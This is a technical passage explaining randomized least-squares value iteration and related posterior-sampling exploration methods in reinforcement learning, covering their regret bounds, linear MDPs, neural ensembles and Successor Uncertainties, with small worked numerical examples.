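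2. It runs a Bayesian linear regression of the targets on the features. If the rows of X are the recorded features and y lists the targets, the weights have covariance C = (XᵀX/σ² + λI)⁻¹ and mean m = C·Xᵀy/σ². Here σ² is the assumed noise variance of a target, and 1/λ is the prior variance of each weight around zero.
3. It draws the weights for step h from the normal distribution with mean m and covariance C.

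Suppose an ice-cream van chooses which street to visit next, and the value of a street with x schools is w₁ + w₂x. The van has made three visits at step h:

| Schools | Reward | Highest drawn value at the next step | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3 |

With σ² = λ = 1, both weights have mean 1. Their variances are 0.375 and 0.5, and their covariance is −0.25. A street with one school has an estimated value of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A street with two schools, which the van has never visited, has an estimated value of 3, with a standard deviation of 1.17.

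If the agent draws w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 1.6, streets with zero, one and two schools are worth 0.7, 2.3 and 3.9, so it picks a street with two. In about 8% of draws w₂ is negative, so the agent prefers streets without schools. The agent then uses the drawn values to compute the targets for step h − 1.

### What the agent samples from

This normal distribution would be the correct posterior if every target were an independent, normally distributed measurement of a linear function. But each target before the last step contains one of the agent's own draws. If both visits to streets with one school led to the same next state, their targets contain the same drawn value. If that value is 1 too high, so are both targets, yet the regression treats them as independent measurements. In the next episode, the agent draws new weights for step h + 1, and the same two transitions get new targets. PSRL avoids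 this problem because it draws from the exact posterior.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* acknowledges that RLSVI does not combine information as a coherent Bayesian method would. The weights for all steps are not jointly normal, because each target contains a maximum over actions.

The same work describes a version that uses all past transitions at every step of the backward pass, where the agent must add the same noise to a transition each time that transition is used. Suppose an episode offers a poorly understood action 16 times, and the noise in its estimated value has a standard deviation of 1. The total over the episode then has a standard deviation of 16 with shared noise, but only 4 with fresh noise at each step, because high and low draws partly cancel. With fresh noise, the agent would therefore be optimistic enough to explore less often.

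Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, shows that RLSVI in a tabular MDP is equivalent to planning in an estimated MDP. In that MDP, the transition probabilities are the observed frequencies, and the rewards are the observed averages plus normal noise. PSRL would sample the transition probabilities as well. RLSVI saves computation only when features let the agent avoid a separate calculation for every state.

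### Stochastic optimism in place of the identity

Because RLSVI does not sample from the posterior, the posterior sampling identity does not hold. Osband and colleagues use stochastic optimism instead. Their theorem covers tabular MDPs with separate rules for each step and independent Dirichlet priors. It bounds Bayesian regret by

Õ(√(H³SAT)).

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* proves the same rate in more detail. The agent initially estimates every action value as H, the highest total reward possible, and gives this estimate the weight of β observations, where β is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. The agent assumes a noise variance of 3H². With H = 20, β = 3 and 97 visits whose targets average 8, the mean is (3 × 20 + 97 × 8)/100 = 8.36 and the standard deviation is about 3.5.

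The proof works backwards from the last step, where the high starting estimate and the large noise make the drawn value stochastically optimistic for the true one. If this holds at step h + 1, it also holds for the highest value over actions, because a maximum is an increasing convex function. The noise at step h then covers the uncertainty about the transition probabilities, by the comparison between normal and Dirichlet distributions that Osband and Van Roy also used for PSRL. The drawn optimal value at the first step is therefore at least as high on average as the true one.

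Regret is again the sum of two terms. The first is the true optimal value minus the drawn value. Its average is zero for PSRL and zero or negative for RLSVI, which is enough for an upper bound. The second is the drawn value minus what the agent earns. It contains noise of order H/√n at the nth visit to each of the HSA combinations of step, state and action, so the sum is of order H · √(HSA · T) = √(H³SAT).

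This bound exceeds the minimax rate for such MDPs, √(SAH³K) = H√(SAT), by a factor of √H, although Osband and colleagues wrote that it matches the lower bound. For an MDP the size of RiverSwim with 20-step episodes and β = 3, the explicit bounds in the later proof fall below the maximum possible regret only after about 5.6 million episodes.

Reviewers at ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, raised two doubts about the method. The first was that values may not stay normally distributed as the agent carries them backwards, but the proof requires only that the draws be stochastically optimistic. The second was that the right λ depends on prior parameters the agent does not know. In experiments on a 50-state chain, learning remained stable for most combinations of σ and λ over several orders of magnitude, but Osband and colleagues warned that too small a σ can end exploration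 too early in noisy environments.

### Experiments with features

RLSVI was designed to generalise, but the theorem does not cover generalisation, so Osband and colleagues tested it experimentally. On the 50-state version of the chain where only the far end gives a reward, they generated ten random features and adjusted them so that some weighted sum equalled the true optimal values. RLSVI learned the optimal policy in about 500 episodes, whereas any method that randomises individual actions would need at least 10¹⁵. Learning time at first rose roughly in proportion to the number of features, then levelled off near 100 features, the number of state-action pairs.

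This test shows how well RLSVI explores when it has good features, but constructing those features required knowing the true values. In a second test, on a chain of 20 states, each of 20 features was a copy of the true values with random noise added, so the features usually could not represent the true values. RLSVI still learned reliably when the noise was moderate, but failed when it was large. A reviewer found this design unrealistic and suggested using fewer features. The test is also fairly easy, since averaging 20 noisy copies reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 4.5.

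In a recommendation task closer to practice, the agent showed each customer five of ten products in turn, and the chance of liking a product depended on the customer's earlier reactions. The task had 4,521 states, and the agent used 110 features that could not represent the true values exactly. Over 1,200 customers, averaged across 100 random versions of the task, RLSVI had less regret than the same regression method with Boltzmann exploration at any of six temperatures. A bandit algorithm that ignored later recommendations did better at first, but RLSVI eventually overtook it. RLSVI also outperformed a policy that knew the true probabilities but maximised only the chance that the customer would like the next product.

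In Tetris, which has more than 2²⁰⁰ states, the agent used 22 features such as column heights and the number of holes. Osband and colleagues compared RLSVI with least-squares value iteration under a tuned schedule of random actions. The two methods scored about 3,500 and 4,500 rows, compared with 3,183 for an older method with the same features. The paper describes RLSVI as the better of the two, although the order in which it lists the scores would give RLSVI the lower one. A reviewer noted that Tetris scores vary widely and asked for more runs than the paper's five. On a board with four rows and only two kinds of piece, where exploration is harder, RLSVI's advantage was much larger.

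### Worst-case bounds for tabular MDPs

Russo proved a bound that holds for every tabular MDP, not only on average over Dirichlet priors:

Õ(H³S^(3/2)√(AK)).

The proof requires only that each draw has a fixed probability of being at least as high as the true optimal value. If this probability is 16% and the true value is 3 above the average draw, then 16% of draws are at least 3 above average. The mean upward deviation, counting draws below average as zero, is then at least 0.16 × 3 = 0.48. So the average draw can be far below the true value only while the draws still vary widely, and they vary less as data accumulate.

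To ensure this probability, Russo uses very large noise. For an MDP the size of RiverSwim with 20-step episodes, where no true value exceeds 20, the noise in episode 500 has a standard deviation of about 545 for an action the agent has never tried and 54 for one it has tried 100 times. In the chain experiments, Osband and colleagues set σ to 0.1.

Russo's bound is larger than the minimax rate by a factor of SH^(3/2), and Russo conjectured that a better analysis could remove the S. *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) reduced this factor to H√S. In *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Dann, Mohri and colleagues cite a later result by Xiong and co-authors that an algorithm with randomised value functions can be optimal in tabular MDPs.

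### Linear MDPs

One of the ICML reviewers asked what kind of MDP guarantees that the optimal values are linear in the features. One answer is a *linear MDP*, in which

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) · ψ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) · ψ_d(s′),

and the mean reward is also linear in φ. The agent knows φ but not ψ. In a linear-mixture MDP, by contrast, the agent knows the component distributions and has to learn their weights.

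For example, suppose a shop's order is 30% fresh food and 70% tins, and tomorrow's stock follows a 30:70 mixture of two unknown distributions. If the stock is worth 4 on average under the first and 8 under the second, its expected value is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8. The expected value is linear in the two shares whatever values the agent assigns to tomorrow's stock. The features can therefore always fit the average regression target, even when the agent has sampled poor values for the next step.

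Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, used this property to prove the first worst-case bound for randomised exploration with function approximation. With high probability, the regret of their version of RLSVI is at most

Õ(H²d²√T + H⁵d⁴ + εdH(1 + εdH²)T),

where ε measures how far the MDP is from being linear. The number of states does not appear, although ψ may contain infinitely many unknowns.

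The noise must outweigh the estimation errors over a whole episode. In the worst case, the errors at all H steps have the same sign and add up to order H, while independent noise adds up only to order √H. Zanette and colleagues therefore increase the noise by a factor of √H.

They must also handle impossible value estimates, such as 50 when H is 20. The usual remedy is to cut off such values, but this would remove some of the high draws that the proof relies on. Their algorithm instead assigns the highest possible value to any action whose features the agent has rarely encountered, and moves gradually to the regression estimate as data accumulate.

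With d = 10, H = 20, ε = 0 and all constants and logarithms set to one, the bound falls below T after 40 billion steps. With ε = 0.001 it never falls below T, because the last term alone equals T. Even with ε = 0, the leading term is larger by a factor of √(Hd) than the bound for a comparable optimistic algorithm. When there are finitely many actions, computation is manageable, with total time over K episodes of order d²AHK² regardless of the number of states.

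### A posterior built from prediction errors

Dann and colleagues reduced the dependence on d from quadratic to linear by defining a posterior over value functions directly. They assume a class of candidate value functions that contains the optimal one. The class must also be *complete*, meaning that applying one step of the Bellman recursion to any candidate for step h + 1 gives a candidate for step h. Linear functions satisfy both conditions in a linear MDP.

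Since a value function has no likelihood, Dann and colleagues build one from the squared difference between the estimated value and the regression target. This squared error alone can be equal for a correct value function and a wrong one. Suppose a cheese is equally likely to mature into a poor one, which sells for 0, or a good one, which sells for 1. The correct value function assigns 0.5 to maturing, 0 to poor cheese and 1 to good cheese. Its squared error is 0.25 at the maturing step and 0 at the sale. A wrong function that assigns 0.5 to everything has an error of 0 at the maturing step and 0.25 at the sale, so the totals are equal.

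To correct this, the likelihood compares each candidate for a step with all the others that are paired with the same values at the next step. No candidate can predict whether the cheese will be good, so the correct function no longer loses weight for its error at the maturing step. The wrong function still loses weight at the sale, where other candidates fit the prices better. The prior also favours functions with a high initial value, for the same reason as in feel-good Thompson sampling.

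The resulting worst-case bound combines the size of the class with a *decoupling coefficient*, which plays a role similar to that of the eluder dimension. In a linear MDP both quantities are of order dH, up to logarithms. If no candidate value exceeds H, the regret is of order

H · √(dH · dH · K) = dH²√K.

This is smaller than the leading term in Zanette and colleagues' bound by a factor of d√H, or about 45 for d = 10 and H = 20. But Dann and colleagues know of no provably efficient way to sample from their posterior. RLSVI can draw the weights one step at a time, whereas their method must draw the functions for all steps jointly.

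### Posterior sampling in Q-learning

By contrast, PSQL, the algorithm in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025), needs little computation but uses no features. For each step, state and action, it stores an estimated value and a visit count n. The agent draws each action's value from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with variance 64H³/(n + 1), and takes the action with the highest draw. It then moves the estimate towards a new target by a fraction (H + 1)/(H + n). With H = 20, this fraction is 0.175 at the hundredth visit, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary average. The larger fraction gives recent targets more weight, because early targets relied on poor estimates.

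Q-learning builds each estimate from earlier estimates for the next step, so optimism is hard to maintain. If a step's estimate can be optimistic only when the next step's is, and then with probability 0.16, the first of 20 steps is optimistic with probability about 10⁻¹⁶. Taking the highest of several draws everywhere would make the estimates too optimistic. By a rough argument in the paper, even two draws per step could multiply the possible error by about 1,000 over 20 steps.

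PSQL therefore chooses actions using a single draw for each. To compute the target, it uses the largest of many draws for only the action with the highest estimated value. Its regret is Õ(H²√(SAT)) with high probability for every tabular MDP. A simpler version with one draw in the target did better in experiments, but Agrawal and colleagues could not prove a bound for it.

The table gives all the rates in terms of T, without logarithms and lower-order terms. The minimax rate for the tabular rows is H√(SAT).

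| Source | Guarantee covers | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Average over independent Dirichlet priors, tabular | H^(3/2)·√(SAT) | One backward regression per episode |
| Russo | Every tabular MDP | H^(5/2)·S^(3/2)·√(AT) | Planning in one estimated MDP per episode |
| Zanette and colleagues | Every linear MDP with known features | H²·d²·√T | One backward regression per episode |
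| Dann and colleagues | Every linear MDP with known features; also other complete classes | H^(3/2)·d·√T | No efficient sampler known |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Every tabular MDP | H²·√(SAT) | One table update per step |

### Ensembles of value networks

A neural network has no simple formula for the covariance of its weights, but an agent can obtain random draws of the weights by training on noisy data. Suppose a single unknown value has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and three targets of 1, 2 and 3 have noise variance 1. The posterior has mean 6/4 = 1.5 and variance 1/4. The agent can sample from this posterior without computing it by drawing a guess from the prior, adding random noise to each target, and averaging the four numbers. This procedure is exact for linear regression but a heuristic for neural networks.

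Retraining a network from scratch before every episode would be too slow. Bootstrapped DQN, from 2016, instead trains several networks in parallel on different random subsets of the data and follows one of them in each episode. If the agent has never received a reward, however, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, and exploration stops. In 2018 Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer addressed this by adding the output of a fixed random network to that of each trained network, so that their predictions continue to differ in unfamiliar states. Computation grows with the number of networks, and a small ensemble represents uncertainty coarsely. For example, with ten equally likely networks, the agent cannot follow a policy with a probability of 1%.

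These methods still lack regret bounds. In 2025 Agrawal and colleagues described their tabular analysis as a starting point for more complex settings.

### How uncertainty spreads between states

Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) argue in *Successor Uncertainties* that many neural-network methods lose an essential property of PSRL. All the values in a PSRL draw come from one MDP, so they are consistent with each other. Suppose a method instead draws the value of every state-action pair independently, from symmetric distributions with the same centre for all actions in a state. Any given action then has the highest value at most half the time, so the chance of a particular sequence of 20 actions is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This is no better than choosing between two actions at random at each step.

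This holds even if the variance of every value is exactly right. Earlier work focused on these variances, requiring uncertainty about later states to carry over correctly to earlier ones. Janz and colleagues prove that meeting this requirement is neither sufficient nor necessary for good exploration. For example, doubling every drawn value makes all the variances wrong but changes none of the agent's decisions.

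RLSVI largely avoids the problem because each target contains a sampled value for the next state. Suppose an agent knows its environment well except for one action, which it has tried once, and the noise in that action's value has a standard deviation of 1. If the action looks attractive and an earlier state leads to it half the time, that state's value varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. A high sample makes the whole route to the action attractive at once. RLSVI may still misjudge its uncertainty because it assumes the same noise variance everywhere. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* suggests resampling the recorded transitions instead of adding normal noise, so that the variation reflects how random each transition has been.

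The objection is more serious for methods that put a Bayesian regression on the last layer of a value network without linking the draws for successive states. Janz and colleagues tested two such methods on a task that requires a long series of correct choices and in which the effects of the actions are shuffled between states. Neither did better than choosing actions at random. High initial values can help by breaking the symmetry, but training a network on familiar states may lower its estimates for states the agent has never visited.

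Bootstrapped DQN solved large versions of the task because each of its networks learns from its own estimates. Successor Uncertainties, proposed by Janz and colleagues, did about as well with roughly a twenty-fifth of the computation. It learns which features the agent can expect to encounter after each action, then draws a single set of reward weights that determines all the values. On 49 Atari games, its median score after 200 million frames was 2.09 times a human player's, compared with 1.60 for Bootstrapped DQN. It did far worse in the shorter comparison with PSDRL. It also treats its estimate of future features as exact, so it can underestimate uncertainty about transitions. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare.
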